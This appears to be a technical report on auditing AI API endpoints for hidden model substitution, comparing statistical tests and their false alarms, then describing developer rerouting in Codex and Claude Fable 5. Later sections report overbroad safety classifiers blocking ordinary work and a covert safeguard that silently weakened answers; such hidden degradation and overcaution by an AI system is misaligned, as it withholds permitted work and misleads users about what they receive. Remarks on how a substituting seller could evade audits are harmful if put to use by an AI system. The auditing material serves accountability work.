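The score is 0.22 if the forest gives the advertised model a probability of 80% and 3.9 if it gives 2%, so a higher score means a less typical answer.

To look for full substitution, IRIS averages the scores and compares that average with averages from genuine batches. A small share of answers from another model would be hard to detect in an average, so to look for partial substitution, IRIS counts the answers whose scores exceed a threshold that the genuine model rarely exceeds, for example 5% of the time.

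IRIS fixes the number of requests before it contacts the suspect endpoint. This prevents the auditor from adding requests until the result looks bad, and it lets the customer know the price in advance. For full substitution, IRIS estimates the number needed from a pilot with batches of up to four answers. The pilot measures how often a genuine batch looks more suspicious than a substitute's batch, an error that shrinks exponentially as batches grow. If the error is 20% with one answer, 10% with two and 5% with three, it halves with each added answer, so six answers should bring it below 1%. In practice, IRIS uses a cautious estimate of the rate of decline because small pilots tend to give slightly optimistic results.

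To detect partial substitution, the auditor first chooses the smallest share of substituted requests worth detecting. IRIS measures how often the reference and each candidate substitute produce tells, then calculates how many requests are needed to detect that share with the desired statistical power. It bases the plan on the candidate that is hardest to detect and picks the probe that needs the fewest requests.

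An auditor can use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of requests in advance. When Zhang and colleagues tried one on mixtures in which a substitute answered 30% of requests, it stopped after an average of 28 requests for one substitute and 68 for another. It detected both more than 99% of the time and flagged under 0.5% of honest streams.

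### Estimating the share and naming the substitute

The fraction of tells also gives an estimate of how much traffic the substitute handles. If $f$ is the fraction observed at the endpoint, then

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f - \alpha_1}{q - \alpha_1}$$

Suppose 5% of the genuine model's answers and 65% of the substitute's are tells. If 18 of 80 answers from the endpoint are tells, $f$ is 22.5% and the estimated share of substituted answers is $17.5/60$, or 29%. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, $q$ is unknown, but setting it to its maximum of 100% gives a lower bound, which is 18% here.

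To name the substitute, IRIS averages the forest's probabilities over all the answers and finds the mixture of known models that best reproduces this average. It leaves the substitute unnamed if the answers aren't similar enough to those of any model in the library.

### What IRIS detected

Zhang and colleagues first tested IRIS on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. IRIS identified the right size 92.7% of the time from one answer and 99.8% from eight. When 20% of the answers came from a different size, batches of eight looked more suspicious than genuine batches 90% of the time, rising to 99.5% for batches of 32. Giving more requests to the pairs that looked harder in the pilot met the accuracy target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number. Both methods averaged about nine requests per pair.

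An adapted version of the rank-based test scored only 58% and 63% on the same mixed batches, where guessing would score 50%. But that comparison used random strings, and Zhu and colleagues designed their test for ordinary questions. In their own experiment, which mixed in answers from a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, their test had considerably more statistical power than Model Equality Testing.

The larger IRIS experiment used 17 commercial and open models through OpenRouter, which make 272 combinations of advertised model and substitute. The researchers recorded 10,200 answers and mixed them to imitate a substituting gateway. For 218 of the combinations, the substitute produced tells at a rate at least 15 percentage points above the advertised model's. With 80 requests per audit, the results for those 218 were:

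| True share | Average power | Combinations detected at least 95% of the time | Average estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 31% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 64% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 87% | 50% |

The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. Removing the substitute from the library reduced the power at a 30% share only from 85% to 78%, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the substitute in advance.

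The number of requests this version of the test needs grows with the inverse square of the substituted share, because the test allows for a fixed rate of suspicious answers from an honest service. An auditor would need about nine times as many requests, or 720, to detect a 10% share as well as it detects a 30% share with 80. For most pairs of clearly different models, a simple ranking of honest and mixed batches needed only half as many requests each time the share doubled: roughly 64 at 5%, 32 at 10% and 16 at 20%. An auditor would again need thousands of reference answers to turn that ranking into a verdict with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

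IRIS could not separate the other 54 combinations well. Some pair closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. In others, the advertised model's answers have no distinctive patterns, so an answer from another model rarely stands out. Five advertised models account for 48 of the 54. IRIS reliably detected a 30% share in about half of all 272 combinations.

Some combinations did much worse than the average. About 8% had a false-alarm rate above 5%, and one had a rate of 56%. The worst cases arose when a short check of the honest model contained no tells by chance, which made the expected rate of tells look like zero. A stricter calculation lowered the average false-alarm rate to 0.65%, but it also reduced the power at a 30% share to 78%, and one combination still had a false-alarm rate of 39%.

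Advance planning was less accurate for partial substitution than for full substitution. In a separate check, the budget planned with IRIS for 90% power against a 30% share averaged 112 requests. Actual power averaged 73% and reached 90% for only 17.8% of the combinations for which a budget could be planned. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to estimating the rates from only about 33 answers per combination. The planned number is therefore a rough guide to how hard detection will be.

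Fang and colleagues, who developed the rival test KBF, got worse results from IRIS's published code. It flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints. When they varied the system prompt and temperature, it flagged 6 of 30 honest endpoints and missed 12 of 60 full substitutions. Part of the gap may be because their version assumed that every honest model produces tells 5% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the rate afresh before the audits in their main experiment. Still, the results from Fang and colleagues suggest that the 1.7% figure holds only when the reference and the endpoint use nearly the same settings.

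### KBF's paired test

In KBF, a single mismatch with the stored answers isn't enough to show substitution, because even the genuine model produces some mismatches. KBF also puts up to ten questions in each request. A seller who routes whole requests sends all of those questions to the same model, so the answers within a request aren't independent.

For partial substitution, Fang and colleagues therefore treat the batch as the unit. The auditor sends each batch once to the reference and twice to the suspect endpoint. Let $A_b$ be the share of mismatches in the reference's answers to batch $b$, and $Y_{b1}$ and $Y_{b2}$ the shares in the endpoint's two rounds. Each round gets a sign, $s_{b1}$ or $s_{b2}$: +1 if the endpoint had more mismatches than the reference, −1 if it had fewer, and 0 if the two were equal. The statistic is the sum of these signs:

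$$T = \sum_b (s_{b1} + s_{b2})$$

Suppose the reference has no mismatches on a batch, while the endpoint has none in the first round and five in the second. The signs are 0 and +1, so the batch adds 1 to the total. If the endpoint runs the advertised model, any of the three sets of answers could equally well have been the reference's. Treating the set with five mismatches as the reference's would give −2, and treating either of the others as the reference's gives +1, so the average is zero. The auditor relabels every batch at random to see how large $T$ gets by chance, and flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the relabelled totals are at least as large as the real one.

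The team tested this on eight pairs of models, with 10,000 simulated audits at each share. They replayed stored answers, randomly choosing which model's answer to use for each request. The table gives the smallest share at which the test detected substitution 95% of the time.

| Advertised model and substitute | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, replaced by Kimi K2 | 34% | 23% |
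| Gemini 3 Flash, replaced by Kimi K2 | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, replaced by Kimi K2 | 42% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, replaced by GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |
| Four pairs with budget substitutes | 22–50% | 15–34% |

Fang and colleagues call the first four substitutes "same-class" to distinguish them from the budget models. The second round helps because a seller who routes at random may send a batch to the genuine model once but is less likely to do so twice. For Opus, two rounds would cost about 50 cents at March 2026 prices, plus the cost of the reference answers.

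The sign test also ignores the size of each difference, so a batch with eight extra mismatches counts the same as a batch with one. If the genuine model mismatches 4.3% of the stored answers, as Opus did, and its mismatches are independent, a batch of ten would contain four or more only about 0.06% of the time. For a substitute that mismatches half the stored answers, the figure is 83%. Four or more mismatches in a batch would therefore be almost conclusive evidence of substitution, and by the first law fewer than 40 batches would be enough to detect a 10% share. However, the genuine model's mismatches probably cluster in certain subjects, which would raise the false-alarm rate. The sign test is weaker partly because it allows for this clustering.

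KBF estimates the share much as IRIS does. If the reference mismatches 4% of the time, the known substitute 54% and the endpoint 14%, the estimate is $(14-4)/(54-4)$, or 20%. If the substitute is unknown, KBF repeats the calculation for several candidates and reports the lowest and highest results. That range is useful only if the real substitute is among the candidates.

### How much of the 2025 argument survives

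Two text-only tests, IRIS and KBF, can often detect random mixing at little cost when an unrelated model answers 20% to 30% of requests. A reseller who pays list price and funds a discount through substitution would need to substitute on about that share of requests.

Cai and colleagues are still mostly right about small shares. IRIS's 80-request audit detected a 10% share less than a third of the time, and KBF's best result was 15%. Zhang and colleagues paired six of the strongest models with one another, and several combinations were undetectable at shares of 5% to 10% even with 256 requests. A reseller who already profits from genuine answers could make a little more this way with a fairly low risk of detection.

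The evidence on quantized copies, the substitutes Cai and colleagues tested, is mixed. In a test with random strings on small Qwen3 models, the 4-bit copy produced tells in 35% of its answers for the 0.6-billion-weight model and 100% for the 4-billion-weight one. The 16-bit versions produced them up to about 5% of the time. By the counting method, detecting substitution in 10% of requests would therefore take roughly 700 requests for the smaller model and 100 for the larger. But these copies are coarser than the 8-bit ones in the 2025 experiment, and the models are far smaller than 70 billion weights, so these results don't yet overturn the original one.

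The newer experiments also mostly leave out the seller who substitutes less often when a request looks like a test. In their main results, each request has the same chance of going to the substitute, regardless of its content or sender.

A test tuned to detect a 5% share would also be even more likely than IRIS to react to harmless differences in how a host runs the model, and IRIS could already tell apart almost every pair of hosts that offered the same open model. *API-TAIL* tries to avoid reacting to such differences by looking for individual answers that are still unusual after allowing for them.

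## How can an audit avoid accusing an honest provider?

A comparison test can show that an endpoint's answers differ from a reference, but not why. A sensitive enough test will flag both dishonest hosts and honest hosts with unusual settings, and an honest host that is flagged has little to offer in its defence.

### How much honest hosts differ

IRIS told apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues pinned requests for three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo) to individual hosts through OpenRouter and collected about 1,900 strings of random bits and digits. A classifier then scored each pair of hosts, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

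A classifier scored 1.00 at separating some hosts of Mistral Nemo from each other, though they advertise the same 8-bit precision. It scored 0.97 at separating a host that served DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits from one that served it at 8 bits. The only two hosts it couldn't separate both ran Llama at 16 bits.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to precision and low-level software. They couldn't verify this, and a score of 1.00 between two hosts with the same stated precision could also come from a swapped model. For each pair, they reported the result from whichever of two prompts separated the hosts better, which makes differences a little easier to find. Still, if almost every pair of hosts differs, a difference alone is very weak evidence of fraud.

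The inference engine, the program that runs a model on a host's hardware, can substantially change the model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five engines in which one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points. The weights, prompts, sampling settings, precision and hardware were the same. In the book's own tests, changing one component of a single engine altered the text on 39–55% of prompts.

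Some of these differences come from engine defaults that alter the prompt or the sampling, such as a hidden marker at the start of the text, and a host can correct those. According to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), others come from optimisations that change how the computer rounds numbers, and they remain after the host has matched every setting. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing only the batch size changed the top-ranked token on 1% of prompts, mostly those where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. An audit that used many such prompts would exaggerate a harmless difference.

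Hidden prompts are common too. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the counts that each model's official prompt format should produce. They found that 44% of the endpoints used a different format, and some of those hosts had added a system prompt.

IRIS is designed not to flag changes of settings, but it can still flag large ones. With 80 requests, it flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time, a large one 30% of the time, and a switch to zero temperature 60% of the time. It flagged a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time and a different model 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider these settings outside the audit's scope, because changing them doesn't earn a gateway more when it bills by the token. But an auditor who sees only a flag can't tell which of these changes caused it.

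### The composite null hypothesis

The usual comparison test asks whether the endpoint's distribution $Q$ equals the distribution $P$ of one reference copy. An auditor who accepts that honest hosts vary needs a wider null hypothesis. Write $C$ for the set of serving configurations that count as honest, and $P_c$ for the advertised model's distribution under configuration $c$. The composite null hypothesis is

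$$H_0: \; Q = P_c \; \text{ for some } c \in C$$

The auditor flags the endpoint only if its answers match none of the accepted configurations. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale in their audit of Llama endpoints, accepting a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights.

Widening the null hypothesis to cover more honest settings makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose a test gives each endpoint a suspicion score. Honest endpoints with plain settings score below 3 in 95% of audits, while honest endpoints with a strong repetition penalty score below 8. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% for both, the auditor has to set the threshold at 8. A dishonest provider with plain settings can then serve a substitute model with little risk of being flagged, as long as its score stays below 8.

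Statistics can't determine which configurations belong in $C$. A flag on a 4-bit host is a false alarm if the auditor accepts 4-bit weights and a detection if the auditor considers them a breach. The composite null does let the auditor check a seller's excuse for an odd result. If the seller blames its temperature setting, the auditor can run the genuine model at that temperature and see whether the result is still odd.

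### API-TAIL, step by step

API-TAIL, from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a composite null to test for partial substitution. It relies on the fact that settings shift a whole batch of answers, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones.

The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and scores every answer with a local copy of the advertised model. At each position $t$, the copy gives a probability for the token that the endpoint returned. The surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The copy's probabilities also give the average surprisal it would expect at that position, $H_t$, and the variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

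$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer the model itself wrote should score around 0, give or take 1. A score of 5 means the answer is far more surprising than chance would explain.

The two-token model from the start of the report picks its less likely token 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. In a 100-token answer, that token should appear about 27 times, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If it appears 60 times, $z$ is 7.5.

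Suppose an honest host runs this model at a temperature of 1.5, where the less likely token appears 34% of the time. If an audit scored the host's answers at a temperature of 1, about 8% would score above 3, or 16 in a batch of 200. API-TAIL avoids this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. At the fitted temperature of 1.5, fewer than one of the 200 honest answers should score above 3. The answer with 60 unlikely tokens still scores 5.5, so the adjustment doesn't hide it.

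API-TAIL then counts the answers that score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, cutoffs and penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts:

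$$\tau = \max_{c \in C} \; q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers above 3, and $q_{0.95}$ is its 95th percentile. In the experiments, $\tau$ was between 5 and 8 out of 200. The audit flags an endpoint that returns more than $\tau$ atypical answers.

### How well API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* tested 26 endpoints classed as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. It used short answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default sampling. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate for any honest endpoint, and the power to detect a closely related model that answered 10% of 200 requests.

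| Advertised model and type of answer | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% |

With other substitutes included, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, answer type and substitute. An audit with API-TAIL cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But it requires the model's weights, so it works only for open models.

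When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long answers, API-TAIL's power depended on who had served the old model. It was 69% with answers from a third-party host but zero with answers from the developer's own platform, where it stayed at 7% or less even when the old model answered a quarter of 400 requests. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the developer's default settings rule out unlikely tokens, which leaves few surprising answers to count. If so, a dishonest seller could avoid detection by running its substitute with similarly cautious settings.

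The false-alarm rates are valid only if the 26 endpoints really served the models they advertised. The team classed them as honest based on their documentation, their stated precision and a short check that they applied the temperature setting, but did not inspect their weights. If one of them was secretly substituting another model, its low flag rate means the audit missed the substitution.

The method also protects only hosts whose settings resemble those in $C$. When the team removed the penalties from the set, API-TAIL flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. It flagged another endpoint, whose host publicly documents that it adds a system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who hadn't read that documentation would have accused the host in most audits.

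### Measuring the size of a difference

A flag doesn't show a customer whether a difference is large enough to matter. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how far a host departs from a trusted reference. They require only text from the host, but log-probabilities from the reference.

Average fidelity loss measures a steady shift. The auditor sends each of 12 fixed prompts to the host 50 times and sorts the one-token answers into categories. If the reference gives category $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the host gives it with probability $q_i$, the distance for that prompt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

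$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the reference's answers fall into three categories 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the host's split is 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between them is about 0.09. Fifty answers rarely match the true proportions exactly, so even an honest host would usually differ somewhat from the reference. Wu and colleagues estimate by simulation how much distance chance alone would produce, subtract it, and average the results over the prompts.

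Extreme fidelity loss is meant to catch occasional bad runs that an average across runs would hide. In each run, the host generates 500 tokens, and the reference calculates how much more or less surprising each token was than expected, as in API-TAIL. The absolute value of the average difference is that run's deviation. After 20 runs, the auditor examines the largest deviations.

The team applied both measures to a DeepSeek model on six third-party hosts and on the official service, which also provided the reference. The table shows the official service and four of the hosts.

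| Host | Average fidelity loss | Median deviation of a run | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 |

The official service passed a test of average fidelity loss against the single reference, and all six third-party hosts failed it. Yet the official service's worst run was more extreme than any run from four of those hosts. StreamLake had the lowest median deviation of all seven services but the second-largest single deviation. Twenty runs are too few to measure rare events well, so the last column gives only a rough ranking.

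Neither measure had much detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond science questions, although seven services are too few to rule out a modest one. A host can therefore clearly fail a statistical test and still answer about as well as the official service.

Long tasks may be different. On Terminal-Bench, DigitalOcean's pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that a longer task gives a rare bad run more chances to do damage. But long tasks are usually harder on any host, and DigitalOcean's gap to its comparators didn't grow steadily with exposure. The team also ran the benchmark and the fidelity tests at different times, so this explanation still needs testing.

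### When researchers test their rivals' methods

Several teams have measured false alarms by changing the settings of a genuine model and running their competitors' tests on it. Fang and colleagues, who developed KBF, used five models under six sets of conditions, which included role prompts such as customer support or medical triage, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and sometimes retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentProv, changed only the system prompt of five small open models, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions.

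| Test | False alarms in 30 trials by Fang and colleagues | False alarms in 15 trials by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | not tested | 8 |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 19 | 3 |
| IRIS | 6 | not tested |
| KBF | 0 | not tested |
| AgentProv | not tested | 1 |

Each team's own test did best in its own comparison, but the teams chose the conditions and had to adapt some of the other methods, so the exact ranking deserves some scepticism. The result for Model Equality Testing is more convincing because two competing groups found the same weakness. A system prompt of a single space made it flag three of Wang and colleagues' five models.

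Gao and colleagues built the test to detect any change in a model's distribution, including quantization, watermarking and faulty sampling settings. A new system prompt does change the distribution, so it is slightly unfair to call these results false alarms. The error is treating a flag as evidence of a different model.

To avoid false accusations, *API-TAIL* recalibrated the test for a composite null, raising the threshold to cover all its legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither Model Equality Testing nor the rank-based test then had any power to detect a substitute answering 10% of requests. In a separate check closer to the original design of Model Equality Testing, with ten answers per prompt, Model Equality Testing still detected nothing when the substitute answered 25% of requests.

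With a single reference, the test flagged nearly every honest endpoint whose settings had changed, and with a wide null it missed dishonest providers. Both results come from researchers with competing methods, and they cover different tasks. Fang and colleagues' trials also included 60 full substitutions, all of which the single-reference test caught, while *API-TAIL* reported only partial ones. The recalibrated test might still detect a provider that uses a different model for every answer. For partial substitution, though, changing the threshold doesn't seem to be enough, and the auditor needs a statistic that is less sensitive to settings.

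IRIS's inventors reported an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but Fang and colleagues found 4 false alarms in 16 tests. The two results are very hard to reconcile. With so few tests, the true rate under Fang and colleagues' conditions could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

Besides the assumed rate of tells from the previous section, another likely cause appears in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. They set a version of the test to flag 5% of honest batches, then compared endpoints with themselves. With four answers per batch, the test flagged 5–8% of batches, depending on the prompt. With 32 answers, it flagged 12–18%. Larger batches don't correct a slightly wrong threshold, and they make it more likely that the error will cause a false flag. Collecting more answers from an honest provider therefore doesn't protect it unless the auditor also collects more reference answers.

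KBF has also raised false alarms. In a larger test with 16 models and five other sets of conditions, it raised two in 80 trials, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers are often inconsistent. It also flagged Kimi K2 when the system prompt asked for approximate answers. A customer could reasonably give that instruction, but KBF can't work under it because it relies on exact numbers.

KBF's record also depends on the decision rule. Fang and colleagues applied a more sensitive test, which compares answers question by question, to the nine reduced-precision hosts that KBF had passed. This test separated four of them from the reference, so an auditor could have reported either that all nine passed or that four differed.

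### How many flags are false?

Even with a good test, many accusations will be false if few providers cheat. Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, 5 of which substitute another model, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the test should flag 4.5 of the 5 dishonest endpoints and 4.75 of the 95 honest ones, so about half of the flagged endpoints are honest.

In general, if a share $d$ of endpoints is dishonest, the power is $\beta$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the probability that a flagged endpoint is dishonest is

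$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\beta}{d\beta + (1-d)\alpha}$$

| Dishonest endpoints in 100 | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.5 | 19 | 19% |
| 30 | 5% | 27 | 3.5 | 89% |

The 20% row uses the false-alarm rate that Fang and colleagues measured for IRIS under altered settings. At that rate, four out of five accusations would be wrong. In the last row, cheating is common in the market, so the same 5% test is quite trustworthy. A flag on a relay selling Claude at 90% off is therefore stronger evidence of cheating than an identical flag on an established host that charges the usual price.

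Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. With independent errors, a second run of the 5% test would leave about 4 true flags and 0.24 false ones, so 94% of the endpoints flagged twice would be dishonest. But a false alarm can have a lasting cause, such as an unusual system prompt that the host still uses when the test is repeated. If every false alarm has a lasting cause, all 4.75 falsely flagged endpoints fail again while a few of the dishonest ones pass by luck, and the share of true flags falls slightly, to 46%.

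### What to do after a flag

The easiest check is to read the host's documentation, which may already explain the result. Next, the auditor can look for a hidden prompt by counting the tokens in a request and comparing that count with the number of tokens billed. A host could falsify the billed number, but one that added a prompt innocently has no reason to.

Wang and colleagues tested nine OpenRouter endpoints, and five reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, and the rank-based test flagged four. AgentProv flagged only the endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, which had the most extra tokens, about 25. The count is useful here because it shows that a hidden prompt could explain every flag, even the one on which all three tests agreed.

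All three also flagged an endpoint for Mistral Nemo whose token count was normal. The normal count removes the most obvious innocent explanation, so this endpoint deserves a closer look. The flag still isn't proof of wrongdoing, because a change of temperature or a faulty inference engine would not show up in the token count.

If the flag remains unexplained, the auditor should repeat the test on another day, pinning the endpoint and collecting fresh reference answers, and then run a different kind of test. For an open model, the auditor can also run the genuine weights with the settings they suspect the provider is using. If a repetition penalty reproduces the strange answers, the auditor doesn't need to assume that another model wrote them.

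Before publishing, the auditor should send the provider the prompts, the answers and the times of the requests, and give it a chance to respond. The provider can look up which machine handled each request, which no outside test can do. This may reveal a bug that an honest provider didn't know about. A dishonest provider can invent an excuse, but the auditor can test it if it names a particular setting.

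Auditors should claim only what their tests measured. Wu and colleagues limit their rejections to the prompts, settings and period of their audit, and say that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anyone intended it. An auditor can defend the claim, for example, that an endpoint's answers differed from the official service's in three tests in November. To say that the company sells a fake model, the auditor needs evidence from inside the company, or a difference that no legitimate configuration of the advertised model can reproduce.

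## Can a test notice routing that depends on the user, the prompt or the time?

In the mixture formula, every request has the same chance, $\epsilon$, of going to another model. Many services instead choose the model based on what the prompt contains, who sent it or how busy the machines are. An audit can detect such routing only if its own requests trigger it. The best-documented examples come from developers that reroute their own customers' requests, mostly for safety reasons.

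### Developers that reroute their own customers

ChatGPT has routed prompts by content since August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model under one name. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and instructions such as "think hard about this". Most users paid a flat fee or nothing, so the choice didn't affect their bills, and a person who selected GPT-5 had arguably asked for the router.

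In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It argued that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently. Subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o, and who still paid the same flat fee, objected to getting a different model in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch.

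Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reroutes requests based on the account as well as the content. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide, describes the system, which launched with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If an automated monitor flags a request as a possible cyberattack, the less capable GPT-5.2 answers it. The program displays a notice, and the model field names GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, GPT-5.2 answers everything the account sends until the user gets approval for security work or the restriction expires. The guide doesn't say which model's rate applies to rerouted requests.

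OpenAI justified this as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that the model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

Users mostly objected to false positives. The guide cites two people the monitor flagged, one while tidying up a user interface and the other while taking part in a machine-learning competition. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber describes Codex becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. They had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but when they turned on logging, they found GPT-5.2 in the model field. It happened again even though OpenAI had verified them for security work. They called the switch silent, so either the notice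 failed or they missed it, but the log did record the change. One post can't show how common such switches were.

Under the gentler system OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, a suspicious request waits for an extra safety check, and the user can choose to retry it with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. The checks can still cover every request from an account with a lot of recent risky activity, including requests unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer who crosses the threshold gets an error instead of an answer. This is much better for an auditor than a silent switch, because nobody can mistake an error for the advertised model's output.

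Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a built-in fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When one flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Fewer than 5% of early sessions involved a fallback.

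Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it could help attackers. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. The company also deliberately made the filters too broad at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

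Text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A harmless request about an attached report could therefore fall back because of one paragraph in the report. After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

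Customers who pay by use pay Opus rates for the Opus answer, and some also pay for the refusal. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal that arrives before any output. It does charge for such a refusal in biology, because it measures few false positives there and wants to discourage repeated attempts to get around the filter. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused 535-token biology request would add about half a cent to the bill.

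### Weakened answers without notice

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic intended users not to see. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, Anthropic's safety report. When a request concerned developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, for example by rewriting the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Since no other model took over, customers would presumably have paid Fable's full price for the weakened answers.

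Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. The revised version of its *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. According to a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic hid the restriction because a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against people probing it for weaknesses. The statement says Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

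Goldman (2026) reports the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, considers it legitimate to keep rivals from using the model for frontier research but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

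Within about two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In the full statement, which frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and would mean more false positives for a while.

That tradeoff seems worthwhile. Users can appeal a mistaken flag only if they know about it, so by quietly weakening answers Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding its own mistakes. The secrecy also cast doubt on far more than 0.03% of answers, because a machine-learning researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had intervened. Replying to the statement, Soroush Fadaeimanesh similarly pointed out that visible fallbacks let a tester filter evaluation results by the model that answered.

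The public learned of this safeguard from the system card, and it would have been hard to find with an outside test. If 0.03% of requests trigger a rule, an auditor needs about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. For the same chance of including one of the most affected 0.1% of organisations, the auditor would have to recruit about 3,000 organisations at random. Asking Fable directly about training systems would be quicker, but the auditor would have nothing to compare the answers with, because the usual reference for a closed model is the developer's own API, and the developer was weakening those answers too.

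### What an audit from one account measures

Another model answers prompt $x$ from user $u$ at time $t$ with probability $\epsilon(x,u,t)$. An audit estimates the average of $\epsilon$ over its own prompts, accounts and testing hours, but customers care about the average over theirs, which can be very different. For example, Fable's fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall at launch, yet Anthropic tells people with cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates.

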